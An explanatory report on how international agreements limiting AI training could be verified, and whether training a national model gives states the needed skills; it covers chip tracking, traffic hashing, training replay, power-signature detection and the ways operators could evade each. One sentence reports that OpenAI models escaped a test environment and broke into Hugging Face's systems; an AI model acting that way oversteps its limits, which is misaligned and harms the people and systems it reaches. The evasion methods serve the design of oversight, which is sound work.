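# Does Building National AI Models Give States the Expertise to Verify AI Agreements?

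## Verification of AI agreements and the case for national model building

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping its rules. Governments do this for treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and since about 2020 a small group of researchers and engineers has been working out how to do it for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). No treaty yet limits the training of AI models. If states signed one, they would need people to design the checks and carry them out in other countries' data centres, perhaps against people with good reasons to hide things. Several governments are paying to train general-purpose AI models at home, mostly for reasons of sovereignty, language and industry. Another possible reason is that a state that has trained a model may understand the technology well enough to check what others do with it. Whether it would depends a good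 deal on what an inspector would be looking for.

### What an agreement could limit

An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts text and other data, cut into small pieces called tokens. A large training run takes weeks or months on a cluster, which is a group of AI chips (often many thousands) joined by a fast network. Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state partway through training, so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. Training and inference can use the same chips, so an inspector cannot tell which is happening in a building just by counting the chips.

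The size of a training run has a convenient measure. Compute is the processing that AI chips do, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and for the usual kind of language model a good estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The model multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Inference needs only the first two. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 18 days.

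A verifier can also do the calculation in reverse, using the number of chips, their speed and the days available to estimate the most that the operator (the party whose cluster is under inspection) could have trained. The estimate is rough, though. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. The formula also leaves out failed runs, side experiments and the text that a model generates for its own later training.

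Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that Washington and Beijing lead a group of states in capping the compute used in training runs and curbing dangerous kinds of AI research. A compute cap is a stand-in for what states would really care about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works with compute thresholds because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to write an ideal rule, which might let a model go ahead only after international approval of a reasoned case that it is safe.

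An agreement could instead restrict how a cluster is used. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, gives the example of an operator who must show that certain chips run only inference, not training. An agreement could also restrict release, allowing operators to serve only models that have passed agreed tests. That is probably harder to check than a cap, because the verifier must know that the model in service is the one that was tested and that the tests were meaningful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges in its *Summary* (2026) that evaluating what the most advanced models can do remains difficult.

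Most verification proposals start from compute because it is the only physical ingredient of AI development. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, whereas chips sit in large buildings that draw a lot of power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that compute is measurable in agreed units and that its supply is narrow, with TSMC alone making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

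### Why states would want proof

A promise to stay under a cap is easy to make, and a state could gain a lot by breaking it. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues, in terms familiar from the Cold War, that a signatory unable to check on the others has reason to assume they are cheating, and so to cheat as well. Even a government that fully intends to comply needs proof of its compliance, because it cannot reassure the others without it.

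Proving compliance tends to expose secrets. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that states fear rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear losing the methods that keep them ahead. The verifier should learn whether the operator kept the rule and, as far as possible, nothing more. Software can do part of this. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's AI testing body) and the AI company Anthropic showed that several parties can inspect a program together and then run it on data they keep private from one another. The technique relied on protections in commercial chips, and Harack doubts that these would withstand a determined attack by a great power.

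Experts disagree about how far off a trustworthy verification system is. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years with a serious effort. In one scheme, this would mean installing special-purpose hardware in data centres and building another data centre that both sides have checked. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert views on checks built into hardware, which ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by researchers from China and several Western countries, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) say only that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Part of the expertise needed to verify agreements is therefore the ability to build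 a system that does not exist yet.

### The open letter of July 2026

For some years, verifying AI agreements was a subject for specialists. Then, on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They worried that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. The term "pacing" is imprecise, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take it to mean moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed.

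One copy of the letter has 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They were still a small minority of the workforce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a tally from the first evening, when 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division had signed. The signatories wanted companies to have the option to slow down, but did not ask any company to do so at once. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, experts said the letter appealed to government because a neutral party was needed to confirm that a slowdown was real and hold every company to the same rules. The letter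 came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Developments since then fall short of verification between states. Washington and Beijing had already agreed at their May 2026 summit to hold talks on AI. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes those talks as vulnerable to disputes over access and verification, among other things. China called the letter a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). In December six American companies pledged to hire external safety auditors by the 31st, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no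 deadline for finishing. Neither government is likely to be satisfied by an auditor that the other country's companies pick and pay, so someone else with the necessary expertise would have to do the checking.

### The claim, link by link

The closest published argument to the claim that model building supplies this knowledge seems to be about government purchasing. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argue that the US government should build AI systems with its own staff, partly because those staff could also evaluate private companies' AI services more accurately. Their argument does not concern treaties. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that mid-sized economies that built advanced models together would have more influence in global AI governance. That influence would not by itself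 make them competent at inspection, however, and the paper expects countries that build models alone to stay behind the frontier.

Extended to verification, the argument needs four links:

1. A state trains a general-purpose model.
2. Its engineers learn how clusters and training runs behave.
3. That knowledge reaches the people who write the verification rules and the people who carry them out.
4. Other states accept what those people find.

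A state has the expertise once the knowledge has reached the right people, but the chain also includes acceptance because an inspection that no other party believes does not help an agreement. The chain also combines three questions that can have different answers: who can design a check, who can carry it out, and whose findings other states believe.

*Against Comparative Advantage* names Japan, Germany and Saudi Arabia among the countries with plans for their own models, but a national programme can involve little training. A team that downloads a foreign model and adapts it to a local language may use a tiny fraction of the original compute, and a team that rents a managed cluster may never see the machines. Either can produce a useful model without anyone in the country having kept a training run going on thousands of chips.

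Engineers who train a national model from scratch will learn what a healthy run looks like and how runs fail, which will help them read an operator's records. But they will not normally encounter an operator trying to deceive them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the hard case as one in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude against the verifier on their government's orders. If verification mostly requires knowing how to detect such deception, training a national model will not teach most of what verifiers need.

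The knowledge then has to reach treaty staff. Much of it is likely to be tacit, learned by doing and not fully captured in documents, so it is passed on mainly through the people who have it. Those people may leave. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, calls workforce the biggest hurdle for public AI programmes and rejects the idea that a government can hire and keep leading experts simply by paying more. Experts who stay may still never meet the treaty staff. The Lowy Institute points to a gap of this sort in Australia, where nothing connects the office that handles nuclear and chemical verification with a new institute that works on AI safety.

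States can reject verification for reasons that have little to do with the verifier's skill. In the test-ban talks of 1963, American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over how many on-site inspections a ban on underground nuclear tests required. Seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, but *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, recounts that neither side's number came from a technical expert. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. A national model programme might even make a state less acceptable as a verifier, because others could suspect it of favouring its own developers or spying for them.

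### The rival claim

If any of these links fails, training a model is not sufficient for useful verification expertise. It might still be necessary, but the rival claim denies this, holding that a state can hire the knowledge it needs or draw it from neighbouring fields such as computer security, supercomputing, hardware engineering and measurement science. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives this claim some support. It singles out experience in computer security research as especially useful, and also describes machine learning and hardware skills as "very applicable".

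Milton (2026) argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead on verification tools. Milton notes that Britain trains no frontier models but has cybersecurity specialists, chip designers and a testing institute that has recruited from American AI companies. Milton estimates that only about 15 engineers in the world work full time on these tools. Milton also runs Amodo, which would stand to gain from such a project, and discloses this interest. Even so, the project would cost far less than training a frontier model, which Abecassis and colleagues put at more than $100 million. Building a national model well behind the frontier would cost less than that, but the state would also learn less about the large clusters that an agreement would cover.

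The rival claim also has a weakness. Engineers hired from AI companies learned their trade by training models, so someone must still build models, even if the state does not pay for it. Lockwood's complaint about government hiring applies as much to a verification team as to a model-building one, though the verification team could be far smaller. The two claims differ on whether a verifier needs first-hand experience of large training runs and, if so, whether a few recruits can bring enough of it. The weaker claim that model building merely helps is plausible, but it does not show that building a model is a better way to gain the expertise than spending the same money directly on verification.

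The evidence on this dispute is all indirect. Design studies list the skills that particular checks would require, and engineers have begun testing some of the tools on real hardware. National model programmes have published accounts of their work, and the staffing of state AI testing institutes gives some idea of where governments have found their experts. The chemical and nuclear treaties offer a longer record, including cases where the inspected industry helped work out the rules. To test the claim directly, researchers could hide a forbidden training run on a cluster and send in two teams of inspectors, one that had trained a large model and one from security and hardware work, to see which found it.

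## What a verifier of AI training needs to know

An operator can break a limit on AI training in four basic ways: it can falsify the record of what its chips did, keep an accurate record of a forbidden run and hope that nobody reads it closely, run secret work on a cluster that the verifier already monitors, or build a cluster that the verifier does not know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* matches a check to each of these. It points out that a cheat will target whichever check seems easiest to beat, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Engineers who have trained a large national model may be very good at reading training records, but that skill is of little use if the other side can move chips to an unmonitored building.

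Design studies describe the checks in enough detail to work out what kind of specialist each would need.

### Counting declared chips

Verification usually starts with a declaration in which the operator lists its chips and where they are. Inspectors then visit, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips between visits. Rules for managed access could limit what inspectors see, letting them check compliance without learning unrelated secrets. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, states could start such inspections immediately if they let each other in. Verifiers could also follow a random sample of new chips from the factory until they are destroyed. During construction, they could compare a data centre with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at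 nuclear plants.

This is work for people who understand buildings, power supplies and stock control. Training a model teaches very little of it.

A more technical method replaces some visits by timing how quickly chips reply to messages. Each chip holds a secret key. Servers in known places send the chip a message, which it signs with the key and returns. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key and use it to fake the chip's location. Preventing this requires hardware security specialists, who study how attackers physically open, probe and alter chips.

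### Finding undeclared clusters

Finding a hidden cluster is closer to intelligence work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several sources that governments can use without the suspect state's permission. Analysts can look for cooling equipment and unusual heat in satellite images, compare a region's electricity use with its declared industry, and check customs records for shipments of more chips than the declared sites could need. They can also look for large payments to chip suppliers. If several of these clues point to the same site, the verifier can ask to inspect it.

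Each method has a known way around it. A state could put the cluster underground, release its heat into a large body of water, build it inside a power plant, or buy the chips through shell companies. Ten thousand AI chips of the H100 generation, with their servers and cooling, also draw only about 14 megawatts, which would stand out in an office block but not in a steelworks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends prioritizing chip tracking over searching for buildings, especially since several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run.

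Experience in training AI models matters both for assessing sites and for interviewing staff. Someone has to judge how small a site must be, and how slow its connection to other sites, to pose no threat. That depends on how well training works across distant clusters, which changes as methods improve. Interviews are useful because large projects involve many people (Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models lists 529 contributors), any of whom might reveal a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility that an operator would send impostors, and suggests checking whether interviewees know what someone in their job should know. An interviewer who has run training jobs would probably be much better at this.

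### Capturing network traffic

A verifier also needs evidence of what a known cluster is doing, but the operator will not want to hand over its traffic. The operator can instead hand over a hash, a short string of digits that a program computes from that traffic data. In practice, nobody can find different data that gives the same hash, so the operator is committed to the original data without having revealed it.

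Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use hashes to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Their design works like this:

1. All traffic passes through a gateway device at the edge of the data centre. Guards and sensors make sure that there is no other way out.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header where a sender could hide a message. It fills them with random numbers that both sides generate together, so neither side controls them.
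3. The device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which stops the sender from signalling through their timing.
4. The device hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator an identical copy of that signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the original data to a secure facility, where it must match.

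The splitter matters because neither side has to trust the other's chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya proposes that each party rely only on processors made in its own country, and that the parties compare results. To take full part in such a system, a state would need a domestic source of simple, trustworthy chips, which a national model programme does not provide.

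Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. They have not yet tested the design on hardware. They also want specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack it, which again suggests that verification needs skills other than model building.

A gateway at the edge makes it harder for an operator to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it doesn't stop the work itself. Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a comparable "digital perimeter" around a cluster. Taps on the links inside the cluster would reveal more, but at 100 gigabytes per second, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Someone would then have to work out from the samples which program the cluster had run. *Verifying International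 Agreements on AI* lists this as an unsolved problem, and solving it would take people who know in detail how training software drives the chips.

### Replaying declared work

Replay tests whether a training record is true by rerunning part of the training. The operator declares its training code, its data and a series of checkpoints, and commits to all of them with hashes. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, runs the declared code on the declared data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

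All this takes place on a secure cluster. The verifier protects the machines from interference, while the operator controls what information leaves the room. Cankaya suggests a way to use AI chips the verifier does not trust. A small, simple computer gives those chips the starting point and the data but withholds the operator's claimed result. Because the chips never receive that result, they cannot produce a false match, and the simple computer only has to compare the two answers.

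Replaying a whole run would cost as much as the run itself, so verifiers would sample. If a share *p* of the intervals is false and the verifier replays *n* of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false interval = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of the 10,000 intervals in a training record are false. If a verifier picks 300 intervals at random to replay, the chance that all of them are genuine is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of picking at least one false interval. Replaying 300 intervals takes about 3% of the run's compute.

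For a run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips, each interval would cover less than three minutes of training. A secure cluster of 1,000 similar chips could replay the sample in five or six days. Storing the full set of checkpoints for a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than 8,000 terabytes, because a checkpoint that includes everything needed to resume training takes up nearly a terabyte.

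The 95% rests on several assumptions:

- **The operator commits first.** It must fix the record before it knows which intervals the verifier will choose, and it must be unable to predict the choice.
- **Replay always exposes a false interval.** If it did so only half the time, the chance of detection would fall to about 78%.
- **The false share really is 1%.** At 0.1%, 300 replays would find a false interval only about 26% of the time. Getting back to 95% would take about 3,000 replays, or 30% of the run's compute.
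- **The costs are even.** The 3% figure assumes intervals of equal size and a secure cluster that does the work as efficiently as the original one.

Shorter intervals would help detect small violations. If the operator divided the same run into 100,000 intervals, 3,000 replays would again use 3% of the compute, but the operator would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. The size of the run does not appear in the formula, which is why sampling suits very large runs.

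### Why replay depends on training experience

An honest replay usually does not give exactly the same numbers as the original run, so a verifier cannot assume that replay will expose every false interval. Handling these differences is the hardest part of the procedure.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and must add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, how engineers divide the work among chips, and the software version. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a small difference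 can grow over later steps.

The verifier therefore needs a tolerance, meaning the largest gap between the replayed and recorded weights that still counts as a match. A strict tolerance leads to false accusations. If it wrongly failed one honest interval in a thousand, a sample of 300 honest intervals would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time, and few agreements would survive many false alarms. A loose tolerance makes it easier to cheat without being detected.

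Cankaya and colleagues estimate the size of this leeway for inference. With one recent replay method, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token a model produces. Across a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that adds up to about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests either removing the sources of variation or measuring them, so that a verifier can tell statistically whether a gap is normal. To measure them, the verifier has to know what to vary. Engineers who run large training jobs see such gaps when they restart a failed run or move it to different hardware, and they know which changes tend to matter. First-hand training experience seems most useful to a verifier here, and this seems to be the best technical argument for building a national model.

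Two points weaken the argument. First, setting a tolerance is part of designing the check, which only a few people have to do, and carrying out the replays is largely automatic. Cankaya wants to remove manual inspection wherever possible, because the system would have to screen millions of pieces of work each day. Second, a careful team could measure the normal spread by repeating the same intervals many times on trusted hardware. The team would need realistic training code and time on a suitable cluster, but it would not need to have produced a model of its own.

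The other reason is that exact replay may make the tolerance unnecessary. Cankaya argues that a verifier can reproduce inference exactly if the operator records five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of inputs the chips process together). Cankaya has demonstrated this only for inference on a small model. At least some developers can also repeat training exactly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, which gives the same result each time. If an agreement required operators to train this way, the verifier would need people who could write the rules for recording a run, but far fewer people who could judge what variation is normal.

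### Checking that a training history is plausible

A training record can pass replay and still be false. Replay shows that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the model was actually trained that way. An operator might work backwards from a forbidden model and invent a compliant training history for it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* collects several such tricks, along with possible defences. An operator could join the records of two different runs. Every interval would then replay correctly except the one at the join, and a sample of 300 from 10,000 would have only a 3% chance of including it. A better defence is a cheap test on every interval, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. An operator could also hide finished weights inside the training data and write "training" code that simply copies them into the model. To block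 this, the verifier could insist that the code has the standard form

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

where W stands for the weights, each g is a gradient (a calculation of how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly) and u is a short rule for turning gradients into an update. The code may then change the weights only by way of gradients, which makes copying much harder to disguise.

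Other tests rely on the usual patterns of training. A model tends to memorize its most recent training data, so a checkpoint that shows no sign of this is suspicious. Performance also tends to improve with compute along a fairly regular curve, so a checkpoint far from the curve needs explaining. The verifier can also require random starting weights and a random data order, which defeats any trick that depends on a carefully chosen sequence. These tests are rules of thumb rather than proof, and someone may find an attack that gets past all of them.

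A verifier must also check that the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running. The simplest version of the calculation is:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a program achieves in practice. Suppose the run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation. The run takes about 18 days. If the operator claims only 30% utilisation, the same run appears to need 24 days. The operator could then secretly use the whole cluster for six days and perform another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the declared run.

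To catch this, the verifier has to know that 40% was achievable for that model on that cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that utilisation of about 50% is already common in training, but that it ranges from below 1% to around 90% across all kinds of AI work. An honest operator with an inefficient cluster could easily appear to be cheating, and the paper suggests verifiers might have to help such operators speed up. Power meters offer a partial cross-check, though the energy a chip needs per operation depends on the work, the temperature and its clock speed. When Meta trained Llama 3, its engineers saw the speed of the run vary by 1–2% with the time of day.

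Experience running large training jobs probably gives the clearest advantage in judging a history. But most of the tricks above are the kind a security researcher would think of. A good team would need both kinds of expertise, and it is hard to say which matters more.

### Testing the finished model

If the agreement also restricts what a model can do, the verifier has to test the model. The operator records a hash of the weights at the end of training, and the verifier confirms that the model being tested has the same hash. The test runs in a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The verifier sees the result but not the weights, and the operator cannot see the questions in advance. Once the model is in service, the verifier can recompute a sample of its answers to check that the operator has not replaced the model.

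An operator could cheat on this test in many ways, too. For example, its code could pass any question about safety to a different, safer model. Harack's doubts about the protections in commercial chips also apply here. According to an interviewee in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whenever security researchers have got hold of a dedicated security chip, they have broken its guarantees.

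Proving that the verifier has the right model therefore mostly requires expertise in hardware security and cryptography. Designing a meaningful test takes other skills. For example, a test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon needs biologists and people who can get the model to perform at its best. Model builders have practice at drawing out that performance, but so do outside testers.

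### The tasks and the skills they need

| Task | What the verifier does | Main skills | Value of experience with large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count and locate chips | Counts chips, installs cameras, follows samples from the factory | Construction, stock control, hardware security | Low |
| Find undeclared clusters | Compares satellite, power, customs and payment data; interviews staff | Power engineering, intelligence analysis | Low, except in interviews and in judging how small a site matters |
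| Capture network traffic | Hashes traffic and later asks for samples of the data | Cryptography, network engineering, hardware security | Low at the edge of the data centre, higher for links between chips |
| Replay declared work | Recomputes random intervals and compares the results | Running large training jobs, measurement science, hardware security | High when setting the tolerance, low afterwards |
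| Check the training history | Looks for invented records and unexplained chip time | Running large training jobs, code security | High |
| Test the finished model | Confirms the model's identity and runs agreed tests | Hardware security, cryptography, model evaluation, subject knowledge | Moderate |

These ratings are based on what each procedure requires people to do. None of the design studies rates the tasks this way, and practical trials could change the ratings. They suggest that training experience is important for two of the six tasks, and that hardware security comes up more often than anything else.

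Design studies of verification can establish what a check requires but not who is able to do it, and they mostly do not try. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that it examines verification protocols, "not what organizations should carry them out", though its footnotes include two estimates of the number of hardware security researchers. One academic interviewed for the paper estimated that the United States has 100 to 200, including graduate students, with only a handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware. Another estimated that Europe has at least 200. The paper also presumes that AI companies have much of the expertise needed to estimate the best achievable utilisation. A design study cannot establish whether a state-funded team with a mid-sized model would have that expertise too.

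### How the choice of limit changes the skills

The table gives most weight to a cap on training compute. Other limits would change what the verifier has to do. If certain chips were allowed to run only inference, the verifier could restrict the connections between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. A network engineer who has never trained a model could inspect such a setup, although someone who has should help decide how slow the outside links must be.

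Rules about how people use a model require more detailed evidence. Cankaya considers an agreement under which operators may run only approved models and must not use them for purposes such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. A verifier could learn almost nothing about compliance with such rules from total compute. It would need evidence about individual pieces of work, and a person or an AI system would then have to judge what the work was for.

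An agreement could also limit capability directly, for example by forbidding models whose perplexity falls below an agreed level. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better.

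Perplexity is easy to calculate, and a verifier using it would not have to reconstruct how the operator trained the model. The verifier would still need expertise to find the right model and choose text that the model had not seen in training. It would also have to account for different models dividing text into different tokens, which makes their raw scores hard to compare.

An operator could also game the score to make a model seem weaker, by flattening the probabilities the model gives to all possible tokens. Its perplexity would get worse, but its most likely token would stay the same, and so would many of its answers. To spot this, a verifier would need to understand how the model produces its probabilities and be able to inspect the code that computes them.

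A limit on perplexity might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards it for success. This can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a verifier would have to check how much reinforcement learning had taken place. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure monitoring hardware attached to AI chips could support some claims about this. Replay is harder to use with reinforcement learning, because one of the strongest defences against an invented training history is to put the training data in random order, and that does not work when the model generates its own data as it learns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that verifiers may be able to get around this by checking that nobody has rigged how the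 model generates the data. Designing that check would take people who know what an unrigged reinforcement learning run looks like.

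## Experiments with tools for checking AI training

Several small teams built and tested tools for checking AI training in 2026. Most used only a few chips and models far smaller than an agreement would cover, and the most promising result for a treaty comes from a simulated data centre. The experiments are still useful evidence about who can design a verification tool, because each tool's builders are named and their jobs are known.

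### Power metering

A verifier could learn a good deal from a meter on a data centre's power cable. The verifier would own the meter and could seal it against tampering, so the readings would not depend on the operator's chips or staff. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how well such readings could be used to distinguish training from inference.

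In each training iteration, the chips compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power. On a large cluster, an iteration takes about a second and the chips go through it together, so the whole job's power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. Inference lacks this regular cycle because user requests keep joining and leaving the batch that the chips process at each step.

The beat drifts, though. Every iteration waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating card or congested link can change the pace for hours, and a test that looks for a single fixed frequency will then miss it. Kimpson and colleagues used a tracking method that engineers developed for passive sonar and astronomers later took up to search for faint, continuous gravitational waves. It works like this:

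1. Cut a five-minute power record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the typical strength in that frame.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies while moving as little as possible.
4. Report training if the score of that path passes a threshold.

The score is:

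V = (1/N) × max [ Σ Lⱼ − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the path's position (from 1 to 23) in frame j, and Lⱼ is the natural logarithm of the relative strength at that position. The maximum is taken over all possible paths. The team set the threshold at about 0.91, which only 1% of simulated records without a large training run exceeded. To pass, a perfectly steady beat must be about 2.5 times as strong as the typical frequency, and a beat that moves one position in every frame must be about 6.5 times as strong. The tracker can therefore follow a real beat as it drifts, while the jumpy paths produced by random noise get low scores.

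When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected at least 96% of runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, even with the widest drift. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with a steady beat but only 23% under moderate drift. A simple meter is enough, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

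A 1% false-alarm rate is still too high for a treaty. Each day contains 288 five-minute windows, so an honest operator's cluster would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore added a second test that accumulates evidence across windows. This test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest operation.

Operators can hide training from the tracker, but doing so can take much more compute. The team tried eight evasion strategies at 46 settings, and at 43 of them the tracker detected training in at least 95% of windows. The most successful strategy hid training in 73% of windows, but over a full day the second test caught 87% of such runs. Watching longer would not have caught nearly any of the remaining runs. The strategy also required 93% more compute to reach the same result, so a cluster using it would get only about half as much training done.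 The team measured this increase on a model with 30 million parameters, and it could be quite different for a large one.

All these detection rates come from a simulation. The training part is based on published measurements and comes from a model that Ko and Zhu built to study the stability of electricity grids. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measured power traces, although the false-alarm rate depends on it. Power records for whole facilities are hard to get because operators treat them as proprietary. Measuring a single chip is a poor substitute because it has no other chips to wait for. On one A100, the rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. The team plans to measure a real cluster but does not yet have the hardware.

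Other experiments have used real chips, with sensors much closer to the chips than a treaty verifier could expect to get. According to Kimpson and colleagues, Gargiulo and Kulp separated training from other work with 97% accuracy using a probe on a chip's power cables, and found that evasion reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98.2% accuracy with the chips' own sensors, but this fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

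Even a perfect tracker would only show that something in the building produces a periodic signal. Large batches of inference might produce one, and the A100's own power management does. A verifier could keep a catalogue of these other signals for each site, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their detectors, but would need access to the site to compile it. The tracker also does not measure the size of a training run, so it is much better suited to checking a rule that certain chips may run only inference than to checking a cap on training compute.

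### Replay and training records

Replay is further along, with working prototypes on real models, though none was designed for treaty verifiers. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) is meant to let readers of machine learning papers trust a reported training run without repeating it. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim for scientists who check each other's work. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) and *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) are for customers who pay a cloud provider to adapt a model and want to know whether the provider did as agreed. All four teams had to deal with records written by the party under suspicion, as a treaty verifier would.

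To allow for rounding differences, Su and colleagues ran the same training on ten types of chip from NVIDIA and AMD, recorded how far the gradients differed at the end of each interval, and set the tolerance at three times what they had seen. In tests on four models, the largest being Qwen3-4B with 4 billion parameters, this method caught every violation they tried, including skipped data and undeclared low-precision arithmetic.

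Detection depended heavily on what the verifier compared. Su and colleagues tested an older method, which compares the weights themselves, on Qwen3-4B with intervals of 2,000 steps. It missed all of their targeted manipulations, while the gradient test caught every one.

False alarms were rare within one set-up, where even the tolerance before tripling rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. But when the team reused a tripled tolerance on a different training dataset, it rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals. At that rate, a sample of 300 honest intervals would produce at least one false alarm about 96% of the time. A treaty verifier would probably have to recalibrate the tolerance for each kind of run, which takes time on suitable chips and a good understanding of statistics. Calibration does not seem to require having built a large model, since Su and colleagues did it on models that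 others had trained.

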